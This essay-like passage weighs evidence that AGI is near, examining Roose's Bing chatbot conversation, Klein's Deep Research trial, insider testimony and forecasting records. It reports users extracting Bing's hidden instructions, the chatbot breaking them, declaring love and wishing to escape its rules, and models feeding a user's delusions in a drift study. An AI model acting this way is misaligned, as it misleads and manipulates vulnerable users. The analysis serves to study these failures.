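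The New Republic published a more argumentative review on 8 December. In *Is the Superintelligence Debate Over?*, Bacharach (2026) opens by admitting that he had ChatGPT list the book's many characters. He found that the models had become accurate at this sort of job, though he still advised checking their work. He wrote that some extreme sceptics will say these tools are "pure vaporware, but they are wrong." Klein had told his listeners the same thing 21 months earlier, also using the word "vaporware".

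However, Bacharach conceded less than Klein wanted. Compiling a cast list reminded him of the ship's computer in *Star Trek*, and he saw it as part of 80 years of useful automation going back to ENIAC, one of the first electronic computers. He also thought the public was "deeply and rightly suspicious" of the AI industry and of executives "who are by turns messianic and apocalyptic".

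## What a striking conversation with a chatbot shows

Several of the columns began with something the columnist saw a machine do, and their critics doubted that this was evidence that AGI is near. People who see such a thing may be tempted to conclude that the system can do the task they just watched, that it has wants of its own, or that its successors will soon do everything. These conclusions need very different evidence. Kevin Roose's conversation with Bing's chatbot is a good first example because the whole transcript is public and researchers now understand fairly well how a program comes to write this way.

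### How a program comes to declare its love

A language model uses the text so far to assign a probability to every possible next token (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023, *Role-Play with Large Language Models*). The program draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. It wrote both "I want to be alive" and the advice about rakes this way.

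Microsoft had put several hundred words of instructions before Roose's first message, where he couldn't see them. Other users had already tricked the chatbot into printing them, and *Bing* (Willison, 2023) reproduces them. Microsoft wanted Sydney to be "positive, interesting, entertaining and engaging", to avoid controversy and to keep its code name secret. Willison guessed that Microsoft had relied on these instructions instead of training the model on people's ratings, the way OpenAI had trained ChatGPT. That would explain why ChatGPT had been public for months without producing anything nearly as strange.

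Instructions like these are only more text for the model to continue, so a strong enough cue later can outweigh them. In *How to Understand Large Language Models through Improv*, McGregor (2023) told ChatGPT never to reply with "two bits", and it agreed. When McGregor then typed "Shave and a haircut...", ChatGPT completed the jingle. Similarly, when Roose guessed the name Sydney, the chatbot asked how he knew, as a person would, which gave away the secret.

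McGregor compares chatbots to improvising comedians, who accept whatever their partner proposes and add to it. He claims that the hidden instructions, the earlier messages and the way people write online can explain every reply Roose got. That is easy to claim afterwards, but the instructions do account for several details that seem eerie in the column:

- The chatbot wished it could see images. Microsoft had told it that the chat box didn't support them.
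- The shadow self was tired of being "stuck in this chatbox". Microsoft had told it that it could act only there.
- The chatbot warned Roose that this was "not the real me". Microsoft had told it to add a short disclaimer when a user set up a test or a piece of acting.

Some of what the chatbot said also came from Roose. Just before the famous lines, he suggested that a shadow self might wish to see images or change its rules, and the chatbot's reply included both wishes.

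Shanahan and colleagues describe this as role play. The company's instructions briefly describe a character, and the model continues the text as that character would. But whatever the user and the chatbot write afterwards adds to that description or replaces it. The model also draws on stock characters and plots in its training data, including the love triangle, "a familiar trope".

This helps explain the declarations of love. Microsoft's account fits them worst, because they continued after Roose had changed the subject. By then the text contained a declaration of love and a married man who kept changing the subject, and in fiction a lover in that position rarely lets the matter drop.

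### Measuring the drift

A chatbot can leave its assigned character without anyone like Roose pushing it. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which Li and colleagues found significant drift within eight rounds of conversation. They suggested that the starting instructions lose influence as the conversation gets longer. According to *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026), the model in that experiment, LLaMA-2-70B, was chatting with itself.

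In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) recorded the internal activity of three models with public weights while each played 275 characters, from consultants to ghosts. By comparing the average of these recordings with the model's normal activity, they could measure how far a model had moved from its usual helpful character. They then had other AI systems pose as users in conversations of up to 15 turns with the models.

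The models stayed close to their normal behavior in conversations about code or writing, but drifted from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI. They drifted most when users pressed them to reflect on themselves, asked what their experience was like, confided something painful or asked for a particular literary voice. Roose spent much of his first hour doing the first two. One model, Llama 3.3, told a simulated user in distress, "I've never interacted with anyone like you before".

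A model's position depended mostly on the user's latest message and much less on its previous position. So long conversations may be risky mainly because people eventually bring up stranger things. This fits the practical answer Roose got when he asked about rakes, but it doesn't explain why the chatbot ended the same reply by talking about love.

To test whether the drift was causing the bad behaviour, Lu and colleagues also replayed some of the worst conversations with the same user messages while holding the model's internal activity within its normal range. One model had originally told a user with growing delusions that they were "a pioneer of the new kind of mind". In the replay, it hedged and nudged the user towards healthier behaviour. The study makes this account of Sydney likely but doesn't prove it, because none of the three models was the one behind Bing and all were weaker than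 the best commercial models.

### Reading a mind into the text

Computer scientists call the tendency to see a mind behind fluent text the ELIZA effect, after a program Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at MIT in the 1960s. ELIZA imitated a psychotherapist by spotting keywords and turning people's statements into questions. Weizenbaum's secretary, who knew it was a program, asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private.

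Roose also knew that Sydney wasn't sentient, and he lost sleep anyway. The effect doesn't require a false belief, so a columnist can sincerely deny having been fooled and still come away with a much stronger impression than the evidence justifies.

Sydney's own statements are poor evidence of whether it wanted anything. Shanahan and colleagues describe a game that shows why. A user asks a chatbot to think of an object and then tries to guess it with yes-or-no questions. When the user gives up, the chatbot names an object that fits all its answers. But if the user regenerates that last reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits just as well, so it never had one in mind. Roose's transcript records a single run, so readers can't tell from it whether Sydney would have declared its love for him again if its replies had been regenerated.

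A program that predicts text would probably have written something like those declarations whether or not it wanted anything, so they are nearly worthless as evidence of whether chatbots have wants. None of this proves that chatbots don't want anything. Shanahan and colleagues were writing mainly about models that developers have not yet trained on people's ratings, and they say it is unclear how well the role-play description fits after that training.

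Role play can still do harm. Shanahan and colleagues point out that if a chatbot can use email or a bank account, someone it cheats while playing a villain loses real money. Explaining a chatbot's behavior as role play therefore doesn't refute Roose's worry that chatbots would influence people, and the conversations Lu and colleagues collected give that worry some support. But the worry is about systems that already exist, and it gives no reason to expect AGI at any particular time.

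### From one encounter to everything

A single conversation with a chatbot shows how well one system did one task on one day. To conclude that AI will soon do everything, a columnist also needs to know how fast it is improving, on how wide a range of tasks, and why the improvement should continue.

| Encounter | Can the system do this task? | Does it have wants? | Will its successors soon do everything? |
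|---|---|---|---|
| Roose and Bing's chatbot, 2023 | It could keep up an emotional conversation for two hours. It couldn't keep to its instructions. | Almost no evidence | Almost no evidence |
| Friedman and GPT-4, 2023 | It could quickly rewrite a short text in several languages and verse forms. | No evidence | Very little, since he watched one kind of task |
| Klein and Deep Research, 2025 | It could probably write a useful report on a well-covered subject. | No evidence | A little, if he was right that it matched his teams |

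The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a piece of evidence supports a claim. It is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose a listener gave AGI a 20 percent chance of arriving by 2028, and thought Deep Research had a 90 percent chance of impressing Klein if AGI was that close and a 60 percent chance if it wasn't. The ratio is 1.5, so hearing that Klein was impressed should raise the listener's estimate from 20 percent to about 27. These numbers are invented, and a listener with a higher ratio should raise the estimate more. For Sydney's declaration of love, the ratio must be very close to 1, because a chatbot of 2023 could have written it whether AGI was three years away or thirty.

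### Klein's report on the Madisonian system

Klein's trial came closest to testing real work. He asked Deep Research for a report on the tension between James Madison's constitutional system, in which the branches of government are supposed to check one another, and today's polarised national parties, whose loyalties cut across those branches. The report arrived in minutes, and he judged it at least as good as the median work his teams produced in days.

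Klein had written a book on political polarisation and had supervised people doing this sort of research, so he would probably have noticed a weak or muddled account of Madison.

But one report is weak evidence of how often Deep Research would do as well. Even if only one in five of its reports were this good, the first one he asked for could have been one of them. If he had asked for five and described the best, the chance of getting one this good would have been about two in three. Ten good reports out of ten would be much stronger evidence, since even a system that succeeded half the time would have only about a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing them.

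Klein also knew that a machine had written the report, which could have biased him in either direction. Readers who expect rubbish may overrate competent work out of surprise, and those who dislike AI may look harder for faults. He was also comparing the report with his memory of various teams' work rather than with other answers to the same question.

Klein's choice of subject matters too, because people have written an enormous amount about Madison and polarisation, much of it free online. One of Read's readers remarked that a program can summarise Madison "because Wikipedia is sitting right there". A journalist's research can also involve phoning people to find out what nobody has published, which Klein's question didn't require.

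A better trial would have been fairly easy to run. Klein could have given the question to several researchers as well as to Deep Research, put all the reports in the same format and removed the names. Other experts could then have ranked them and checked the references. If Deep Research had ranked in the middle, Klein's claim about the median would have been well supported, but only for background reports.

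### Form and function

Arvind Narayanan, who had warned about people being wowed by the report format, called their mistake "form-versus-function confusion". A report's form is its headings, references and measured tone, and its function is to give readers accurate information. With human authors the two usually go together, because someone who can write ten orderly pages with footnotes has normally read the sources. A language model can write those pages without getting the facts right, so readers can no longer use a report's form as a quick test of its accuracy.

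An early example came from Microsoft's launch demonstration of Bing, which included a summary of the clothing company Gap's finances and a comparison with its competitor Lululemon. Willison found it compelling until Dmitri Brereton checked it and discovered that many of the figures were made up. Bing gave Lululemon's earnings per share as $1.65, for instance, when they were $2.00. Checking such output takes far longer than admiring it, and the people who check it also make mistakes. Brereton had faulted Bing for mentioning the cord of a cordless vacuum cleaner, but Willison later found that a version with a cord existed.

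People who used Deep Research for longer, or on subjects they knew, were often less impressed:

- Evans, in *The Deep Research problem*, examined a sample report from OpenAI's own product page, choosing it because it was about smartphones, which he knew well. Read counts him among the writers who found the flaws of earlier chatbots underneath the authoritative tone.
- Thane Ruthenis, whom Willison (2025) quotes, had at first found some of the summaries "so information-dense and intelligent!" He later decided that most of it was "just AI slop underneath", and the effect wore off.
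- Kucharski, in *The shallowness of Deep Research*, had seen PhD applicants paste in project proposals from ChatGPT, an older kind of product. When scored, these ranked among the weakest, with generic statements and poorly chosen references. Applicants who do this may be weaker anyway, but at least their proposals competed directly with other people's.

The economist John Q had a more mixed experience. In *Is Deep Research deep?* (2025), he found Deep Research useful for exploring unfamiliar literature on birth rates and took steps to catch invented references. *Adventures with Deep Research* (2025), published on Crooked Timber, describes another project he used it for in December. He was almost ready to publish when he noticed that the references were incomplete, and each later draft lost more material and was worse written. If he had stopped at an earlier draft, as Klein could with his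 single report, he would have reported a success.

He finally asked Deep Research why it was failing and got a fluent explanation about an "illusion of continuity" in models that handle long texts. The explanation may be right, but it is also the sort of thing a language model would write in reply to that question, just as Sydney produced an answer when Roose asked about its shadow self.

Researchers are developing better ways to judge such reports. *DeepTRACE* (Venkit, Laban and colleagues) splits each answer into separate statements and checks which sources support them. *DEER* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2025) warns that AI judges can miss errors that only a specialist would recognise. This counts in Klein's favour, since an automatic score would not have replaced his knowledge of the subject.

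### What users notice first

Klein's report had faults as an experiment, but it was a good answer to anyone who thought AI couldn't produce useful research, because one success refutes a claim that something is impossible. This is true even though he chose the question himself and the next report might have been bad.

Klein was also right that something had changed. The month after his interview, OpenAI released BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to check. The Blaze reports that Deep Research answered 51.5 percent correctly, compared with 1.9 percent for GPT-4o with web browsing. Short answers are much easier to grade than a report on Madison, so this result doesn't confirm his comparison with his teams. But it does show a very large improvement in finding information, which a regular user could have noticed before seeing the scores.

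Roose's encounter is an even better example of why individual users' experiences matter. According to Microsoft, 71 percent of testers gave Bing's AI answers a thumbs up in the first week. But a few people who talked to it for hours discovered a kind of failure that this figure didn't reflect, and it took almost three years for Lu and colleagues to trace similar behaviour inside a model.

Users are much less reliable when they estimate how much AI helps them. In 2025 METR, the group that measured growth in the length of tasks AI can do, ran a trial in which 16 experienced programmers completed 246 real tasks on software projects they knew well. For each task, METR randomly decided whether they could use AI. The programmers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24 percent, and afterwards they thought it had cut it by 20 percent. The tasks actually took 19 percent longer with AI.

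The tools dated from early 2025, and programmers have far better ones now, so the slowdown is probably out of date. The gap between impression and measurement is still a reason for caution, because these were experts judging their own work soon after doing it. Klein made the same kind of estimate with much less evidence when he judged that a few minutes of Deep Research had matched days of work by a team.

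## What the word of insiders is worth

Ezra Klein had used Deep Research himself when he praised it. But he was relying on what other people had told him when he told listeners that AGI might be two or three years away, so they had to decide how far to trust those people.

There are good reasons to trust insiders. People in AI labs use systems that the public won't see for months, and they know what their employers plan to build next. Klein's callers had sharply cut their estimates of how long AGI would take, which suggests they had seen something new. Some of them, like Ben Buchanan, didn't work for an AI company and had no product to promote.

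### Eyewitnesses and forecasters

In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how a layperson can decide which of two experts to believe without becoming an expert. He compared the layperson to a juror who hears two eyewitnesses contradict each other. The juror didn't see the crime, but can find out whether each witness was there and how good their eyesight is.

An insider can be an eyewitness to an unreleased model solving a hard problem, but "AGI will arrive in 2027" is a forecast. Knowing about an unreleased system should help a lot with predicting the next six months, because the public will probably be using that system or its successor by then. It helps much less with predicting the next three years. For that, insiders have to extend trends, as Buchanan did when he talked about drawing lines on a graph, and outsiders can see many of the same graphs.

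Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a layperson might have about experts. Klein's listeners had a little of each:

- **The experts' arguments.** Buchanan gave a few of his. The unnamed callers' arguments didn't reach the audience.
- **Agreement from other experts.** This was most of Klein's case.
- **Appraisals by people qualified to judge, including formal credentials.** Listeners knew what sort of places the callers worked in, but not what they did there.
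- **Interests and biases.** Klein pointed out that no big lab was paying Buchanan.
- **Track records.** Listeners learned that the callers used to expect AGI later, but not whether any of their earlier predictions had come true.

Goldman thinks track records may be the layperson's best evidence. A prediction that only experts can assess today often becomes one that anybody can check. He gives the example of a solar eclipse over Santa Fe in 2130, which ordinary people can't predict but will easily notice on the day.

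### Financial interest

Gary Marcus objects that the AI industry benefits when people believe AGI is imminent. "How else to justify the lavish valuations", he asks. He also thinks the industry has fooled many people in government who aren't technical experts.

Interests can distort what people honestly believe as well as what they say. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38 percent of studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with only 5 percent of those sponsored by drug companies. That difference could arise without anyone lying. In the same way, an engineer with shares in an AI company may sincerely find the case for AGI a bit more convincing than it is.

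Owning shares in an AI company is a reason to discount what insiders say, but not to ignore it. Suppose an engineer has a 90 percent chance of saying that AGI is near if it is, and a 30 percent chance if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is 3. If owning shares raises the 30 percent to 60, the ratio falls to 1.5, so the engineer's statement is still some evidence that AGI is near.

Insiders also say things that are awkward for their employers. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* mentions a signed statement in which more than 1,350 employees of leading AI companies called for an international effort to develop the tools needed to manage the speed of AI development. People who cared only about their shares' value would hardly ask for a way to slow their own product down. Some executives may warn about their product's power as a way of advertising it, but a theory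 that counts both boasts and warnings as salesmanship is very hard to test.

Buchanan did have a reputation to protect, since the chip export controls he defended look wiser if AGI is close. But where his opinion came from matters more. If people in the labs convinced him, he was honestly passing on their forecast, and his opinion isn't independent evidence for it.

### What ten insiders add up to

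In a made-up example, a listener gives AGI a 10 percent chance of arriving within three years, then hears insiders say that it will. Each report has a likelihood ratio of 3, so the first one raises the odds from 1:9 to 3:9, which is a 25 percent chance. The table shows how ten reports could change the listener's estimate.

| What the listener hears | Odds multiplied by | New odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
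| One report | 3 | 3 to 9 | 25% |
| Ten independent reports | 59,049 (3 multiplied by itself ten times) | 59,049 to 9 | Over 99.9% |
| Ten reports that amount to two independent ones | 9 | 9 to 9 | 50% |
| Ten reports that would have come whether or not AGI was near | 1 | 1 to 9 | 10% |

These numbers are only an illustration, and nobody knows the true ratio for a lab employee. But the same ten phone calls can justify near certainty or no change in belief, depending on how the callers formed their opinions and why they called.

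Goldman makes the point about independence with a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Someone who has heard from the guru learns nothing more by hearing from a thousand followers. He then proves a more surprising result. Take two experts, X and Y, who both believe a claim. The likelihood ratio for the pair is X's own ratio multiplied by this fraction:

(chance that Y agrees with X if the claim is true) ÷ (chance that Y agrees with X if the claim is false)

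If Y would agree with X 80 percent of the time whether X is right or wrong, the fraction is 0.8 divided by 0.8, or 1, and Y's agreement adds no evidence. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector". Y can still disagree with X fairly often, as long as the disagreements are no more common when X is wrong.

Y's agreement counts as evidence only if Y is more likely to reject the claim when it is false than when it is true. Goldman describes two ways this can happen. Y may have separate evidence, as a second eyewitness or a scientist who ran a different experiment would. Or Y may have heard X's reasons, looked hard for flaws in them and found none.

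Klein's callers probably had some independent evidence. AI companies hide their unreleased models from one another, so if someone at Google and someone at OpenAI had each watched a new model improve much faster than expected, those were two separate observations. But people in the field read the same papers, follow the same benchmarks, move between the same few companies and go to the same parties, including the ones where people asked Kevin Roose if he was "feeling the AGI". The callers' agreement on two to three years is also a little suspicious, because independent forecasts of something this uncertain would normally vary more, although Klein may have simplified what he heard.

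In *Belief Dependence*, Barnett offers a test that is easier to apply, which is to ask whether someone could have predicted the agreement in advance. He imagines that Dawn tells a chicken's sex from its head movements, while millions of other people go by its strut. Both methods are right 90 percent of the time. Dawn decides that a chicken is female, and the millions all decide that it is male. A bystander who knows all this should think the chances are about even, because the millions all used the same method. If most people in the labs arrive at their dates by extending the same few curves, then the agreement of hundreds of them is little better evidence than one person's forecast.

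Barnett is partly answering the philosopher Jennifer Lackey, who argues that an opinion borrowed from someone else can still count as evidence. If a student copies a classmate's answer in a logic exam only after making sure that the classmate is good at logic, the copied answer is some evidence that the classmate is reliable. The same applies to AI researchers. Many of them like to argue, so an engineer who came to expect AGI because of a colleague's reasoning has probably looked for flaws in it. The engineer's agreement is therefore stronger evidence than the spread of a rumour, but how much stronger depends on whether the engineer would have noticed bad reasoning.

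### Who calls a columnist

People who think AGI is decades away have no reason to call Ezra Klein about it, so the last row of the table is more realistic than it may look.

Suppose 5,000 people work in or close to the leading labs, and 60 percent of them would believe AGI is near if it were, but only 20 percent if it weren't. Belief is again three times as common if AGI is near, with 3,000 believers instead of 1,000. A columnist who hears from ten believers can't tell which is the case, because even 1,000 could easily supply ten callers. The columnist would need to know what share of insiders believe AGI is near, and can't learn that from the people who choose to call.

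The columnist could learn much more by picking ten of the 5,000 at random and calling them. If six said AGI was near, the listener's 10 percent would rise to about 84. If only three did, it would fall to about 2, even though three insiders saying that AGI is imminent would sound impressive on a podcast. (This assumes that the ten made up their minds separately, so the real changes would be smaller.)

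Selection also starts well before any interview, because people who expect AGI soon are more likely to want a job at a company that is trying to build it. Roose presumably chose for himself many of the people he interviewed for his book, but the 150 or more interviews still have this problem because they were with people at the leading AI companies.

Still, selection doesn't fully explain Klein's callers. He had been talking to people in AI since 2018, and the calls he described came within a couple of months. If alarmed people are always available, a sudden rush of them suggests that something had changed. It may have been the technology, as the callers said. It may also have been the change of government in January 2025, which gave former White House officials more freedom to talk and a new administration to worry about. The public statements are harder to explain by selection, because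 Demis Hassabis had been giving his estimate publicly for years before it got shorter.

### Earlier whispers

Max Read objects that insiders have been saying for years that AGI is near. He concludes that even the cleverest of them lack "much credibility when it comes to timelines."

Some insiders' predictions of AGI have already slipped or failed. A commenter on *The case for AGI by 2030*, an article by Benjamin Todd, noticed that Dario Amodei of Anthropic had predicted something very like AGI in two to three years, and was still saying two to three years twenty months later. Elon Musk and the programmer Victor Taelin both made predictions for the end of 2025 that turned out to be wrong. Musk's, recalled in Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*, was that AI would be more intelligent than any single human. Taelin, according to *2025 in AI predictions*,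 was willing to bet up to $100,000 that his own company would have AGI, which he defined as a program that could prove theorems in a proof assistant as well as he could.

On the same list, Aidan McLau, an AI researcher, gave a 60 percent chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. These are seven famous mathematical problems, each with a million-dollar prize. No AI solved one that year, but AI produced a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, about nine months after McLau's deadline. Two months later, a mathematician at Anthropic, working with the company's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 published AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for this kind of achievement. As late as November 2025, the median expert in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*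 (2025) gave only a 60 percent chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to, by 2040.

So a list of insiders' mistakes doesn't settle much. Someone deciding whom to believe also needs to know whether anybody else did better.

### Todd's comparison

In October 2026 Todd, who co-founded the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, published a comparison of this kind, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd 2026). He checked forecasts by several groups against about 18 months of progress. Many of the forecasts came from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which puts the same questions to AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events). Todd had joined the panel in August 2025, and he included his own forecasts.

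| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems | Todd, who was more optimistic than most: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd, well above the average of every group: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
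| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, at the current rate | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. The leaders of AI companies were mostly slightly too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that what they said would happen in six months took six to 18 months.

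Todd also explains why his early forecasts were too low. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he didn't know whether that would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread what low scores meant. On this kind of curve, going from 2 to 4 percent is as big a step as going from 10 to 20, so a model with a very low score may be only a few steps from a good one.

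Other evidence supports the same conclusion. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, whose forecasts Roose had quoted in 2022, predicted that by December the best AI model would succeed half the time at software tasks that take a person 24 hours. The best model in January could do so for tasks of about five hours. Less than two months later, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported that a new model had already reached about 12 hours, with a margin of error of 5.3 to 66 hours. The philosopher Dan Williams recalls a 2022 tournament in which superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI achieved one in July 2025. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, is sceptical that superintelligence is imminent, but thinks that the people who predict it are right about where AI is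 heading and that the real dispute is about speed and scale.

The best-documented forecast by a former insider is "AI 2027", the scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo discussed with Ross Douthat. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that, on the measures they could quantify, AI had progressed at roughly 65 percent of the speed in their scenario, an estimate they later raised to about 75 percent. They were grading themselves, but anyone can check the predictions and results in their spreadsheet. Like Todd's company leaders, they expected progress too early, but their error was smaller than that of most people, who expected it too late.

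### How far Todd's result goes

Todd's rule of thumb gives insiders less credit than it seems to, because 18 months is three times as long as six. If it held over longer periods, the two to three years that Klein heard about in March 2025 would mean two to nine years, or any time from March 2027 to March 2034. Nobody has tested the rule over periods that long, and insiders' advance knowledge of new models should help them less with such long forecasts. A company leader who is slightly too optimistic about the next model could easily be wrong about AGI by five years.

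Also, the rows in Todd's table aren't independent, and neither were Klein's callers. If AI improves faster than expected overall, maths scores, programming scores and revenue will probably all beat the forecasts. One lucky guess about the overall speed could therefore make someone look good on every question.

Not every group of outsiders underestimated AI progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses a survey in which people predicted AI's progress over 2025. The median forecast was close on several benchmarks but too high on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults. Lifland and Kokotajlo report that respondents expected a score of 88 percent by the end of the year, and the best model scored 81. The same people underestimated AI companies' revenue by about half.

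Most of these measures are also test scores, and test tasks are tidier than real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared estimates based on benchmarks with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. The benchmark estimates of how long a task AI can complete 80 percent of the time were 33 times as high as the figure from OpenAI's real work and 41 times as high as Google's. For the original AI 2027 scenario, the ratios were above 110. So some of the evidence insiders can see suggests a later date for AGI, and a columnist who hears only about the impressive new model misses that evidence. Most forecasters, including Todd, were also right that AI wouldn't yet have large effects on GDP or employment.

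The experts and the company leaders still disagreed about AGI itself in late 2025. Gizmodo contrasted the LEAP results with Amodei's forecast of AI "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027. The panel's closest question was about a scenario of rapid progress by 2030, and news of the result made it sound as though the average expert gave that scenario a 23 percent chance. A commenter on *Introducing LEAP* pointed out that the question had actually asked what share of the panel would say in 2030 that the scenario had come true. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs LEAP, then corrected its report. The comparison with Amodei's forecast is odd because the experts were predicting their colleagues' future opinions, which isn't quite the same as predicting AI progress.

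Even with these limits, Read's verdict looks too harsh. Insiders have been too early, but company leaders predicted what AI would be able to do in the following year or so more accurately than the people usually thought to have better judgement. Marcus's record on these short-term forecasts is worse than the company leaders'. According to Todd, in July 2025 Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was one of the few people to foresee how fast AI would advance in mathematics, and Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy".

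### What a columnist could disclose

Klein couldn't have named people who spoke to him in confidence, but he could have told listeners a good deal about them without giving anyone away:

- how many there were, and how many had contacted him first
- how many employers they came from, and how many owned shares in an AI company
- what they had seen for themselves, and what they had heard from others
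- what they had predicted two or three years earlier
- how many insiders he had approached who disagreed

A columnist could say all of this in a few sentences: "Eleven people told me this, and nine of them approached me first. They work at three companies, and seven own shares. Four have used a model that isn't public yet. I then called twelve others at the same companies, and five agreed." These numbers are invented, but with real ones a reader could tell roughly which row of the table applied.

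The last item is the most useful and takes the most work, because Klein would have had to find insiders who weren't alarmed and ask them why. Marcus would gladly have come back on the show, but he could say nothing about what was happening inside the labs.

A columnist could also ask each caller to write down something that should happen within a year if they are right, such as a score on a particular test or a job that AI will be doing, and publish the answers when the year is up. The callers could stay anonymous. After two or three rounds, readers would have a track record they could check themselves, as Goldman recommends. Asking for predictions would also discourage callers who only wanted to share a feeling.

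In March 2025, a columnist who wanted to know whether AI was speeding up research inside a lab mostly had to ask someone who worked there. Some of the evidence no longer depends on an insider's word. Naam could make his comparison because OpenAI and Google had published figures on their own use of AI. Williams cites a METR assessment that found Anthropic's models had been improving on benchmarks at nearly twice their earlier rate since October 2025, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the recent acceleration.

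## Whether a former sceptic makes a better witness

Klein and Roose had no inside knowledge, but both could tell readers that they had changed their minds. Roose wrote in 2025 that he had "come to believe" AI was bigger than most people understand. Klein (2023) used the same phrase in *My View on A.I.* to introduce his fear that AI would soon change faster than was safe for society.

A story in which the author doubted, met with evidence or an experience, and now believes is a conversion narrative. The form comes from religion. Anyone who wanted to join a Puritan church had to tell the congregation the story of their own transformation, according to Lyons, Hasell and colleagues (2019), in *Conversion Messages and Attitude Change*. In columns about AI, the full version has five parts:

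1. The author used to doubt that AI mattered so much, or that AGI was near.
2. An encounter or a run of conversations weakened the doubt.
3. The new belief is upsetting.
4. Other people think less of anyone who holds it.
5. The author warns readers to act.

Klein's "This Changes Everything" has all five. He had often thought the people building AI were nuts, but he kept talking to them. Taking their ideas seriously felt weird. He compared the moment to the first weeks of Covid, when anyone telling their family to stock up on toilet paper "sounded like a loon". He then warned that humanity must adapt faster or slow the technology down.

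Klein also wrote that "Skepticism is more comfortable." This is slightly unfair to doubters, since it suggests that they doubt in order to feel better, and comfortable beliefs are sometimes true. Scepticism may also be uncomfortable in some company, such as at a San Francisco party full of AI engineers.

The other columnists fit the pattern less well. Friedman never mentions having doubted AI before Mundie showed him GPT-4. Roose complained in 2025 about the social penalty for believing AGI was near, but he had been urging readers to take AI seriously since 2022, so he was not a recent convert. His sharpest change of mind on record was about Bing, which he praised and then feared within about a week.

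### When Klein changed his mind

Marcus laments Klein's conversion in his reply to the Buchanan interview, writing, "I miss the old Ezra." Two years earlier, Marcus wrote, Klein had been perhaps the only major pundit who didn't believe AGI was imminent. Klein had called much of what language models wrote "surprisingly hollow" and compared it to bullshit, which the philosopher Harry Frankfurt defined as talk with no real relationship to the truth.

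The dates make this story hard to accept as it stands. Klein made the comparison with bullshit when he interviewed Marcus in The Ezra Klein Show's *A Skeptical Take on the A.I. Revolution* (2023), dated 6 January. "This Changes Everything" followed on 12 March. So for nearly all of the two years that Marcus had in mind, Klein had been telling the public that AI might soon make the world unrecognisable.

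Klein may not have changed much in those nine weeks either. The extracts in *A skeptical take on the AI revolution* (Bownds, 2023) show him both agreeing and arguing with Marcus. When Marcus called the system under ChatGPT "the king of pastiche", Klein asked whether people don't produce pastiche too. He said that if someone asked him about the Buddhist concept of emptiness, he would mostly be averaging things he had read.

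Klein's point about bullshit also had little to do with how capable AI was. In the passage he read out, Frankfurt compares bullshit to a counterfeit, which may be an exact copy and is wrong only because of how it was made. Klein was afraid that ChatGPT would make bullshit effortless to produce without making accurate information any easier to produce. That is frightening only if the bullshit is convincing, so someone can have this fear and also believe that AI will transform the world.

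Marcus was right that something had changed by 2025. Klein's callers had given him a date for AGI, and he now thought much more highly of AI's writing. He even thought it "slightly damning" that the Biden administration hadn't used Anthropic's Claude to write its memos. But listeners who took him for a new convert would have thought that Deep Research and the callers had convinced him of something he mostly believed before GPT-4 came out.

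### Brooks and Hofstadter

In July 2023 David Brooks, another Times columnist, wrote about somebody else's conversion in *‘Human Beings Are Soon Going to Be Eclipsed’* (Brooks, 2023). He writes that he had recently become an "A.I. limitationist", believing AI would be an amazing tool for tutoring children or summarising meetings but no match for a human mind. He had been pleased to find a 2018 essay in which Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, argued that Google Translate processed text without understanding any of it. Then he read in an AI newsletter that Hofstadter had changed his mind.

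Brooks phoned Hofstadter, who said that ChatGPT was "scaring the daylights out of me" and that he was jittery almost all day. Hofstadter had long argued that intelligence is the ability to find the essence of a situation, mostly by analogy. For example, people who hear a spurned author say he never wanted readers anyway think of sour grapes. His reason for worrying was that AI couldn't do this reliably two years earlier and now did it all the time.

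Hofstadter's account is better than most conversion stories because he had a test before the machines seemed to pass it, though it is less clear that they really did. In research Marcus cited in 2025, GPT models often failed on altered analogy puzzles, which suggests that Hofstadter was generous in judging the models reliable.

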